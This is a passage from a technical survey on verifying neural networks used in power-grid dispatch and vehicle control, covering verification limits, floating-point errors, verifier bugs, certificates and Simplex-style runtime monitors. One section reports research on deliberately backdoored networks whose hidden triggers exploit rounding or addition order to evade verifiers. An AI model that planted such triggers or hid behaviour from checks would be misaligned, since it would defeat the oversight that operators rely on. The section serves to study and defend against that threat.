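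Random samples miss these cases because independent loads average out. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If these were all the same size, the total load in a random sample would have a standard deviation of about 1.2% of its maximum, and practically all of the 100,000 samples would lie between 75% and 85% of that maximum. A sample in which every load is high at once will not occur.

The worst cases lay at the edge of the load range, where a network has training examples on only one side, so it helps to train on a wider range than the one in use. When Venzke and colleagues checked networks for three of the grids between 68% and 92% of maximum load instead of 60% to 100%, every worst case shrank by more than four-fifths. Training on a wider range does not help much at peak demand, because the test grids often had no valid dispatch above 100%, so there would be few correct answers to train on.

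The true worst cases could be larger than these figures, which Venzke and colleagues call exact. To save time, they treated every unit that never switched in their 100,000 samples as permanently active or permanently inactive, which covered 56% of the units. They did not prove that those units cannot switch elsewhere in the range, and samples are a poor guide near its edges. The certificate that no load pattern overloads a line on the 57-bus grid has the same gap. The whole calculation took about five minutes per network on a laptop, so it would probably have been feasible without the shortcut on at least the smaller grids.

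### Verifying the cost

A dispatch can respect every limit and still cost more than necessary. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for the demand at which a neural network's dispatch costs the most compared with the cheapest one. Their network's final layers repair its output so that it satisfies power balance and generator limits for every input. The dispatch can still overload lines, but each overload adds a penalty to the cost.

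The cheapest dispatch is itself the result of an optimisation, so the search for the largest difference in cost between it and the network's dispatch contains a second search. Chen and colleagues removed the inner search by letting the solver compare the network's dispatch with any valid dispatch. Since the solver maximises the difference in cost, it will pick the cheapest dispatch anyway. On a grid of 1,354 buses, this cut the number of on/off variables from 7,281 to 1,353.

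Their specification moves all loads up or down together by a chosen percentage and lets each load differ from the rest by up to 5%, which is more realistic than fully independent loads. The solver settled every case on 57 and 118 buses within a minute. On 300 buses, it took 2.9 hours when the overall level could move by 5% and did not finish within six hours at 10%. On 1,354 buses, it did not finish any case, even with the overall level fixed. When the overall level could move by 20% on that grid, the solver could only bound the worst extra cost between $0.58 million and $236 million, a range too wide to be useful.

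### Why alternating current makes proof harder

The DC equations are an approximation (the current is still alternating, despite the name). On a line without losses, the power flow is

P = (v₁v₂ / x) · sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the voltages at the two ends, x is the line's reactance, or opposition to alternating current, and θ₁ and θ₂ are angles that describe the timing of the voltage waves. The DC version sets both voltages to their nominal value and replaces the sine with the angle itself. At a difference of 10 degrees this overstates the flow by 0.5%, and at 30 degrees by nearly 5%. If both voltages are 5% low, the line carries about 10% less than the DC version predicts. And because the DC version fixes the voltages, it cannot express a voltage limit at all.

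Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, write the full equations for each bus i as

pᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢvⱼ|Yᵢⱼ| cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − δᵢⱼ)

qᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢvⱼ|Yᵢⱼ| sin(θᵢ − θⱼ − δᵢⱼ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the active and reactive power fed in at the bus, and Yᵢⱼ and δᵢⱼ describe the line to bus j.

Unlike a ReLU unit, which becomes exactly linear after one split, a sine or a product stays curved however finely the tool divides its range. If two quantities each vary over a range of width w, the tightest linear bounds on their product are off by up to w²/4. For w = 0.2 the error is up to 0.01, and halving both ranges reduces it to 0.0025. Further splits shrink the error but never remove it, so the verifier can approach the true worst case without reaching it. On a large grid, it has to bound thousands of such terms at once.

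Giraud and colleagues avoid the sines by describing each voltage with its real and imaginary parts instead of its size and angle. Every limit then involves only products and squares, which are still curved but easier to enclose than a sine multiplied by two voltages.

### Training against the worst case

Giraud and colleagues also used certified training, penalizing an upper bound on the worst violation of each limit over the whole load range, computed by linear bound propagation. They applied it to two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with every load between 60% and 100% of nominal.

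In one design, the neural network predicts the generator settings and a conventional power flow program computes the rest. The result always meets demand, but the program works by repeated approximation, which the verifier cannot analyze, so the proof covers only the generators' power and voltage. In the other, the neural network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs, so a verifier can check them all. The table covers the second design, with figures "per unit", where 1 unit of power is 100 MW on these test grids and 1 unit of voltage is the nominal voltage.

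| Buses | Active power violation, ordinary training | Trained on bounds | Found in 5,000 tests | Voltage violation, ordinary training | Trained on bounds | Found in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.9 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 71.0 | 2.32 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 172 | 17.2 | 3.70 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 0.76 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

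Giraud and colleagues reported an overall improvement of one to two orders of magnitude. They eliminated line overloads on the 57-bus grid and reduced them at least sevenfold on the others. Training the 793-bus network on the bounds took 28 hours instead of 20.

Part of the improvement is in the proof rather than the network. A violation of 3,820 units would be 382,000 MW on a grid whose total load is 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose bounds and time limits of 100 to 300 seconds per search. The violations found by testing hardly changed with the new training. The largest active power violation went from 0.75 to 0.76 on the 793-bus grid and from 0.10 to 0.30 on the 57-bus grid. The new training mostly produced networks that a verifier can bound, which is valuable but not the same as making their ordinary answers safer.

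The remaining violations are too large for practical use. On the 793-bus grid, 4.66 units is 466 MW. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can clamp a generator's setting to its limits but cannot clamp a line flow or the voltage at a customer's bus, because physics determines these. A guarantee that voltage goes no more than 0.35 beyond its limit still allows a level that would damage equipment. The tests found a violation of 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35.

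Another gap is that the limits verified for the voltage design do not include power balance. The predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus that can differ from the real demand. Over the whole 793-bus grid, the mismatch in active power was about 1%, but at individual buses it averaged 15% for active and 28% for reactive power, compared with 10% and 18% under ordinary training. The verified line flows are therefore for a grid state slightly different from the one that would occur.

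Narrower networks might be easier to verify. Khandelwal and colleagues started with a very small network for the 118-bus grid and added units only while accuracy improved. They ended with two layers of 50 units, compared with widths of up to 1,024 in earlier work, and a cost only 0.05% from the optimum. They argue that this makes verification feasible but did not run a verifier. Results from Giraud and colleagues suggest that width is not the only obstacle. The bounds for their voltage networks stayed loose even over very small load ranges, which they blame mainly on the products and squares.

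### The power-flow problems in the verification competition

The annual competition includes a set of AC power-flow problems, called ml4acopf, in which the demands vary and the verifier must bound how far a network's predicted solution violates the grid's limits. The problems include the power flow equations, so a tool must handle sines and products as well as ReLUs. In 2025 the set was in the extended track, which fewer tools supported. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT were entered in every set and NNV was entered in this one, but CORA, NeuralSAT and nnenum were not. α,β-CROWN always splits a ReLU's range at zero, but it splits a curved function's range at whichever point gives the tightest bounds.

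This measures how many tools can attempt AC problems, not how often they succeed. The set moved to the regular track in 2026, so more developers now have a reason to support it.

### Networks that switch lines off

In dry and windy weather, utilities sometimes switch off power lines so that they cannot start fires. Choosing which lines to switch off while keeping as many customers supplied as possible takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, even with simplified AC equations. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 9.6 million weights to choose the lines immediately. They then let loads vary by up to 25% in either direction and searched for inputs that lead the network to cut off the most demand, assuming that operators afterwards adjust the power stations as well as they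 can.

The search took between 1 and 31 seconds. It always found more lost load than the worst of 100 random inputs, with 15% to 56% more on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids and about three times as much on the 24-bus grid. On the 14-bus grid, the worst inputs combined high active demand with low reactive demand. An engineer might not think to test this combination, because high reactive demand is usually what strains a grid. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive demand leads the neural network to switch off more lines.

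Despite the word "verification" in the title, this result proves only a lower bound on the harm the network can do. The search can miss a worse input, and its simplified physics tends to understate the lost load. The result can justify rejecting a network, but justifying its use would require an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work.

### Graph networks and voltage limits

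A graph neural network keeps a short list of numbers for each bus in the grid, and each layer updates that list using the lists of neighbouring buses and the properties of the connecting lines. In three layers, information can travel across at most three lines, so the output for one bus in a 118-bus grid typically depends on only 15 to 35 buses. A verifier can ignore the others without losing precision.

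Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) used this in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* to check whether predicted voltages stay within their limits, for example between 0.94 and 1.06 times the nominal voltage on the 39-bus grid. They started from 100 simulated operating points per grid and let the active and reactive power inputs vary slightly around each. The table shows the share of voltage outputs they proved safe for networks that predict power flow.

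| Variation in power inputs | 24 buses | 39 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% |

Verifying each operating point took 5 to 19 seconds at 1%, and up to 84 seconds for networks that predict the optimal dispatch. Nearly all the proofs for those networks succeeded. Letting the electrical properties of the lines vary by 1% as well changed the shares of proofs that succeeded by at most 0.2 percentage points.

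At larger variations, the proved share on the 24-bus grid fell to 54.5% (at 2% variation) and 2.2% (at 5%). Tumlin and colleagues conclude that the network's predictions become unreliable at larger variations, but the verifier returned "unknown" for 96.7% of the outputs at 5% and found very few violations, so the drop may come mostly from loose bounds. In either case, the proof covers only minor fluctuations, because wind output can change by far more than 5% in an hour.

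The property is also questionable for a network that predicts power flow. An operator wants such a network to predict a bad voltage when there is one, yet a network that always predicted the nominal voltage would satisfy the property. A bound on the difference between the predicted and true voltages would be more informative, but the proof would again have to include the AC equations.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

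Some grid controllers react to frequency or voltage many times a minute, so an engineer has to know that the closed loop will settle. Instead of training a network and then verifying it, researchers have designed networks that are stable whatever weights training finds. The argument is easiest to see for one generator connected to a large grid:

δ′ = ω

Mω′ = p − k sin δ − Dω − u(ω)

The generator's angle relative to the grid is δ, and ω is the deviation of its speed from normal. M is its inertia, p the power driving it, k the strength of its connection and D its natural damping. The learned controller is u, for example a battery that absorbs power when the speed is too high. Now define an energy

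E = ½Mω² − k cos δ − pδ

Differentiating it and substituting the two equations gives

E′ = −Dω² − ω·u(ω)

If u always has the same sign as ω, both terms are zero or negative, and the energy falls whenever the speed deviates from its normal value. The generator settles like a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. After a whole grid loses a power station, its frequency may settle slightly away from 50 hertz. The same argument then works only if u is monotone, meaning that it never decreases as ω rises.

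A network can be monotone by design, for instance

u(ω) = Σ aᵢ max(0, ω − bᵢ) − Σ cᵢ max(0, −ω − eᵢ)

with every a, b, c and e zero or positive. Each term can only push u upwards as ω rises, and u(0) is 0. The training software can enforce the signs by storing each parameter as a square. Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang used a monotone network for frequency control in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, and Yuanyuan Shi and colleagues applied the idea to voltage in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*. No verifier is involved, so the size of the network does not matter.

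The proof assumes a lossless connection, a controller that acts instantly and a disturbance too small to push the system out of its stable region. The result can fail if the controller acts in steps instead of continuously. Suppose an inverter, the electronics that connect a solar panel to the grid, adjusts its reactive power once a second, and each unit of adjustment changes the local voltage by 0.1 units. If the controller makes k units of adjustment per unit of voltage error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1k. With k = 5 the error halves each time. With k = 25 the factor is −1.5, so a voltage 2% too high becomes 3% too low and then 4.5% too high. Because both controllers are monotone, the designer must also cap the slope, and the safe cap depends on the wiring of the local grid, which can change.

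Stability means that the frequency eventually settles, but not that it stays within limits on the way. In continental Europe, automatic devices start disconnecting customers when the frequency falls to 49 hertz, which could happen even with a stable controller.

### Conditions outside the proofs

Nearly all the dispatch proofs assume a fixed grid layout with every line in service. If three identical parallel lines share 300 MW and one fails, the load on each of the other two rises from 100 to 150 MW. A neural network whose only inputs are demands gives the same dispatch before and after the failure. The classifier of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis is an exception because its training labels took single outages into account. The dispatch networks of Venzke and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Giraud and colleagues do not account for outages.

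Engineers could repeat the proof for each layout. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so at five minutes each, checking every single-line outage would take about 15 hours on one laptop. Checking all 17,205 pairs of lines would take about two months, although the work is easy to divide among many computers. Training may take more work than the proofs, because a network that is wrong for a given outage needs new examples before any proof can succeed.

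The proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. The ranges that Tumlin and colleagues checked cover small errors in the power readings, but not a meter stuck at yesterday's value or an outage that nobody has reported to the control room. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator, MISO, lacked a reliable picture of its grid for hours, partly because its software had outdated information about which lines were in service. In that situation, a dispatch network proved safe for the grid in the database could have overloaded the real grid.

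The proofs also cover only one dispatch at a time, while a large power station may need an hour to change its output substantially. Two consecutive dispatches can each respect every limit and still be impossible to carry out one after the other. Giraud and colleagues list limits on how fast output can change as future work.

All of these results come from public test grids and simulated operating points, and none of the studies reports a trial in a control room. Real transmission grids often have many thousands of buses, more than the largest grid for which anyone has completed the exact searches described here. The grid operator ERCOT still lists optimal power flow only as a potential use of machine learning, and Swissgrid has not disclosed whether its reserve-activation software contains a neural network.

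## From the proved network to the running system

Verifiers treat a neural network as a formula over exact real numbers. A car or a control room runs a program that rounds the result of almost every step. That program runs on a particular chip with readings from real sensors, and engineers replace the network from time to time. A correct proof about the formula may therefore not hold for the program.

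### Additions in a different order

The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can hold 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them, so a program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216. If the program then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0, but if it subtracts before adding 1, the result is 1. In the 64-bit format both orders give 1. Engineers seldom control the order, because a graphics processor divides a long sum among many cores and the libraries that run networks rearrange additions for speed.

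A property proved for a function's formula can fail in the program that computes it, because the program rounds. The SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), which some designers use in place of the ReLU, always increases with x in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. Rounding makes the denominator increase by a third more than x does, so the result falls.

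These errors are usually tiny. In the toy grid, 32-bit numbers near 300 MW are 30 watts apart, so one rounding adds an error of at most 15 watts. For longer sums, a textbook bound holds whatever the order of addition. If a unit adds n products whose absolute values total S, the 32-bit result is off by at most about n × S × 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 50 products totalling 1,000 MW, that is 0.003 MW, and an engineer can allow for it by proving that the network stays within a limit slightly below the real one. However, the bound grows from layer to layer and may become too loose to use in a deep network.

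A classifier has no such allowance near the point where its label changes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched near that point and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which the incomplete verifier CROWN gave wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network that caused numerical errors in a verifier's optimiser, so the verifier missed a hidden malicious behaviour.

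Those attacks exploited the verifier's arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier whose bounds are correct for the formula can still be wrong about how the network behaves on the device. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added units that compute sums like the one above. The result depends on the device's number format or its order of additions, and the network uses it as a trigger to give wrong labels. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor with PyTorch, labelled 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

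Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight caught the easiest order-based trigger, but none caught the hardest one or the number-format trigger. The hardest order-based trigger did not go off in any of the eight environments they tried, although some possible order would set it off.

These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary training does not produce a weight of 2⁵³ beside a weight of 1. The result therefore matters most to a manufacturer that buys trained networks from a supplier it does not fully trust. The textbook bound would probably expose these triggers, because it grows with the size of the weights and would become too wide for any proof to succeed. Szász and colleagues also prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the device if it uses the device's order of operations, number format and rounding. This is feasible for sequential C code of the kind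 ACETONE generates, which has a fixed order, but much harder on a graphics processor, where the order can vary between runs.

### Proving the program itself

Another approach is to verify the C program that runs the network using tools that model every rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 weights. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and gave no answer for the rest.

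CBMC answered the most programs correctly (371) but got 121 wrong. ESBMC, which all the authors help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. The tools solved 42% of the tasks on single layers but only 3% of the 296 tasks on small control networks, which do things like balance a pole or dock a spacecraft. The control tasks came from the neural network verification competition, where tools had already settled them over real numbers. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

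In the same study, Manino and colleagues translated the competition's networks into C and replayed the known counterexamples for 208 false properties. The counterexamples still worked for 206 of them. This suggests that rounding seldom changes the answer for an ordinary network, though the sample includes only small networks and only properties that fail.

### Networks stored in 8 bits

Many devices store weights as 8-bit integers. Integer additions give the same result in any order as long as none overflows, which is why Jia and Rinard suggested such quantised networks as a way to avoid the rounding problem. But quantisation changes the weights, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised one.

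In the toy grid, suppose the device stores the weight 0.98 in steps of 1/128. The nearest value is 125/128, or about 0.9766. The original network keeps the line within its 150 MW limit for every demand from 10 to 200 MW, but the quantised network overloads it at every demand above 171 MW. At 200 MW, the quantised network sets the expensive station to 49.3 MW instead of 50, which leaves 150.7 MW on the line. The earlier proof therefore doesn't apply to the device.

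Verifying the quantised network directly is harder in theory. Bachiri (2025, *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*) notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, harder problems too. Like the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, this result concerns the worst case.

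Engineers can avoid exact integer reasoning by treating rounding as a disturbance. For the ACAS Xu networks, Bachiri uses the verifier Marabou to find the largest disturbance that leaves a property true, then uses a second tool to choose a number format precise enough to keep the rounding error below that limit. Engineers usually choose the format first and hope that the property still holds.

The latest version of NNV lets weights vary within a range. Tumlin and colleagues equate 8-bit rounding with a variation of 0.2% of the range of a layer's weights. With that variation in one layer of a digit-reading network, NNV proved that the label would not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The comparison varied only one layer at a time, but converting a network to 8-bit rounds every layer. The method also covers only weight rounding, since NNV does not yet model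 integer arithmetic.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are programs too and can have bugs. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found for the first time that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant rule also accepted those that missed by up to one millionth. The table shows the wrong verdicts on the regular track, including any claimed violation without a valid counterexample.

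| Tool | Strict rule | Tolerant rule | Where most of the tolerant count arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classification (403) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | Problems with hidden counterexamples (18) |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 photographs (19) |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | Problems with hidden counterexamples (12) |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Small camera movements (2) |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | |
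| nnenum | 0 | 0 | |

The tolerant count may be too high. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the loosened one. Their 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input still earns its points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the limit can still depend on numerical details.

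Disagreements between tools reveal an error only if one of the tools finds the counterexample. Two benchmark sets in the 2025 competition avoid this problem because their proposers knew the answers in advance. One of them, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them with a solution and half without. NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN got all 100 right. SobolBox got ten right and received 33 penalties, which the organisers gave for wrong verdicts and for claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

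SoundnessBench has 50 problems, each with a counterexample hidden where the usual searches are unlikely to find it, so any claimed proof is false. NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 of the problems and CORA 18. Under the strict rule, these 30 false proofs earned ten points each, apparently because the counterexamples that contradicted them did not reproduce exactly on the organisers' machine. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had proposed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues plan to consider using known answers as the ground truth in future.

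Some of these errors result from a tool's design. SobolBox samples many inputs, refines the most extreme results and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such a verdict as high-confidence but unsound. NNV's sampling mode offers only a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer can use both to look for failures, but should not enter their "proved" verdicts in a safety case as proofs. CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT are designed to be sound, so a false proof from one of them points to a programming error or rounding inside the tool.

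### Certificates that a small program can check

Running the network on a reported counterexample easily shows whether it is wrong. A wrong proof is harder to detect unless the verifier also produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

The network with two ReLU units from the earlier section on verification methods shows what a certificate contains. The proof that y never exceeds 1.2 had three cases. When both units are active, y equals 2x₁ − 1, so any input giving y ≥ 1.2 would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.2. But multiplying the input limit x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. The certificate for this case is little more than the multiplier 2. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction in exact fractions, then does the same for the other cases and confirms that together they cover every input.

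The checker does no searching, so it can be short enough for people to review or even prove correct. Any multipliers that are zero or positive give a valid limit when the checker recalculates it exactly, however the verifier found them. A rounding error in a multiplier can therefore make a proof fail, but it cannot make a false claim pass.

In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou. They reported that, on the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou almost always produced certificates with minimal extra time. Certificate size becomes a problem for larger networks. If each case needs one multiplier for every limit, an ACAS Xu property with about 1,240 splits and a thousand limits needs roughly 1.2 million numbers, or 10 megabytes. A proof with a million cases on a network of 100,000 units would need at least 100 billion numbers, or 800 gigabytes. The checker would have to process them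 in exact arithmetic, which is far slower than the graphics-processor arithmetic used to produce them. Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

Certificates would have exposed the false proofs on SoundnessBench but would not have helped against the triggers of Szász and colleagues, because the checker, like the verifier, works with the formula rather than the device.

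### Readings outside the proved set, and false readings inside it

A proof covers only the inputs in its specification. When a network has few inputs, a conventional program can check exactly whether their current values are covered. In the toy grid, it only has to check whether demand is above 200 MW, the limit of the proof. The same kind of check is useless for a camera network whose proofs cover tiny changes to chosen pictures. Two successive frames from a moving car usually differ by more than that, so practically every real picture would fall outside the proved set.

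Engineers therefore estimate whether a picture resembles the training data. Common methods measure how far the network's internal values lie from those that training pictures produced, or compare the answers of several separately trained networks. At ten pictures a second, a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary pictures raises a false alarm every ten seconds. Loosening the alarm threshold so that it rejects only 0.01% cuts false alarms to about one every 17 minutes, but lets more strange pictures through. Engineers can measure how many it misses only for the kinds of strange picture they have thought to test, so the evidence for a camera network remains statistical even when it includes proofs.

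A faulty sensor can also produce a false reading inside the proved set. Suppose the meter in the toy grid sticks at 180 MW while demand rises to 250 MW. The reading passes the range check, so the proof applies, and the network's answer of 30.4 MW is safe for a demand of 180 MW. But the line must carry the other 219.6 MW, and its limit is 150 MW. A separate meter on the line would reveal the fault, because the line flow and the station's output would add up to 250 MW, not 180 MW. Control rooms already make such comparisons across the whole grid, in a calculation called state estimation.

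Unusual combinations of readings can also reveal a fault. Suppose two towns have demands with a correlation ρ of 0.9, and a and b measure how far each is from its average, in standard deviations. The distance of a pair of readings from normal is

D = √((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²))

If both towns' readings are 2 standard deviations above average, as on a cold evening, D is 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, D is 8.9, although each reading alone is unremarkable. The second pair probably comes from a broken meter or a local power cut.

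Closed-loop proofs also assume a model of how the vehicle moves, and a computer can compare the model's predictions with the vehicle's actual motion. If a proof assumes braking of at least 3 metres per second squared, a car closing on the one ahead at 5 metres per second needs a gap of at least 4.2 metres to match its speed without hitting it. If ice reduces braking to 1.2 metres per second squared, the car needs 10.4 metres. The comparison reveals this only once the car has started to brake, when the gap may already be too short. Detecting ice earlier takes other evidence, such as wheel slip or the outside temperature.

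On a grid, software can compare the list of lines in service with the one the proof assumed. This check is exact if the list is up to date, but MISO's was not on the day of the 2003 blackout. Slow changes are easier to catch. If a new data centre pushes demand above 190 MW more often each month, the operator has time to prepare a new neural network and a new proof before demand reaches 200 MW.

### After an update

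Retraining changes the weights, so a proof about the old network no longer applies, and earlier test miles may no longer count. The specification still applies, and so does any proof that does not involve the network, such as the proof that a control envelope keeps a car safe. Only the check that the new network stays inside the envelope has to be repeated.

A proof that covers a range of weights can survive a small update. In the toy grid, the line stays within 150 MW for every demand from 10 to 190 MW as long as the weight is at least 0.979. An update from 0.98 to 0.985 therefore needs only a check that the new weight is at least 0.979, not a new proof. If the range extended to 200 MW, 0.98 would be the lowest weight that works, and any reduction would make the claim false. In a larger network, retraining usually changes every layer at once, and methods like NNV's become slow and give loose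 bounds when many weights vary.

Engineers can reuse more of an earlier proof if they retrain only the last layers, since the bounds on the earlier layers still hold. They can also reuse the list of cases into which the verifier split the problem. A verifier spends much of its time finding which units to split, and after a modest update the same splits often work again, although the tool must recalculate the bounds in each case. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and colleagues reported that this kind of reuse made verification of updated networks 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. These speedups are useful but too small to make a proof practical if it would otherwise take months.

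Verification time is no longer an obstacle for small networks. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN typically needed six to nine seconds for an ACAS Xu problem, so one machine could repeat all 186 in under half an hour. A manufacturer can run such checks on its own servers before sending an over-the-air update to its cars. If a retrained network fails a property the old one met, the manufacturer must retrain it again, perhaps with the counterexamples added to the data, and delay the release. A large camera network has no complete proof to repeat, so each update depends on new tests.

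A fleet may also contain several generations of onboard computer, and a proof that accounts for rounding covers only one combination of network, number format, library and chip. The network that failed when it processed one image at a time but worked with ten had the same weights in both runs, so changing only the library or the batch size can invalidate the proof and require a new check.

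## Conventional checks placed around a learned component

Engineers can avoid repeating a proof after every update by leaving the network unverified and putting a small conventional program between it and the machinery. This program checks each command and overrides the dangerous ones. It can prevent the network's errors from causing harm only if it can recognise a dangerous command and has a safer alternative.

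### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller, now often a neural network, runs the system most of the time, while a much simpler, verified controller stands by. At every step, a monitor selects which one controls the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while a system was running.

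The trusted controller can be less capable than the untrusted one, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. For example, a network may drive a car across a city while the trusted controller can only brake in its lane. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot as another possible untrusted controller.

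Suppose S is the set of states from which the trusted controller provably keeps the system safe. Before passing on a command, the monitor must check that

every state the system could reach before the next decision lies in S

If this holds, the monitor can let the command through, because the trusted controller could still keep the system safe one step later. If not, the trusted controller takes over now, while it still can. A system that starts in S therefore never leaves it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use the same reasoning for their control envelopes, but they proved before deployment that a network stays inside its envelope. A monitor enforces the envelope during operation, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. They must still prove that S is safe, that the physical model is accurate enough, and that the monitor's code is correct.

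ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and has a clause on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

Designing the switch is the hard part, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). If the monitor switches too late, the trusted controller can no longer prevent a crash, and if it switches too early, the network is seldom used. While the car is moving, the paper's method repeatedly computes all the positions the car could reach in the near future. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, a collision-avoiding controller takes over.

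Some systems have no simple controller that can be verified. For these, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking the backup controller's commands during operation. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands, and a monitor tests whether the sequence would keep the system safe. The system always stores one sequence that has passed this test. It follows the untrusted controller's command only if a new sequence beginning with that command also passes, and otherwise it carries out the stored sequence. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft, and the system provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

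Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A car would then crawl or stand still after a single bad command. They added a rule for handing control back and retrained the network during operation to correct the behaviour that had caused the switch. Retraining is acceptable because the safety argument does not depend on the network's weights.

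### Barrier functions and a braking example

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces the controller. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as possible, and it often relies on a control barrier function. This is a formula h for the safety margin, positive in safe states and zero at the edge. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) applies the method to car following. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is

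h′ ≥ −γh

where h′ is the margin's rate of change and γ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. The margin may shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains, so it never drops below zero. For h to qualify as a barrier function, every safe state must offer at least one command that meets the condition.

Suppose a car is closing on a lorry at w metres per second, with a gap of p metres, and the lorry keeps a constant speed. If the car can always brake at b, it needs w²/2b metres to match the lorry's speed, so the margin is

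h = p − w²/2b

If the car accelerates at a, the gap changes at a rate of −w and the closing speed at a rate of a, which gives h′ = −w − wa/b. The condition then becomes

a ≤ −b + bγh/w

Because the filter adjusts only one command, it takes the smaller of this limit and the network's request. The table shows the limit for a closing speed of 10 metres per second and b = 3 metres per second squared.

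| Gap (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration, γ = 0.5 | Highest permitted acceleration, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23.3 | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| 30 | 13.3 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 16.7 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

If the network wrongly commands a constant speed all the way, the filter starts braking at a gap of 36.7 metres with γ = 0.5 and 26.7 metres with γ = 1. A Simplex monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds would not override the network until the gap is about 17.7 metres, and would then brake at the full 3 metres per second squared. All three prevent the collision, but they differ in when they first override the network and how abruptly the car brakes.

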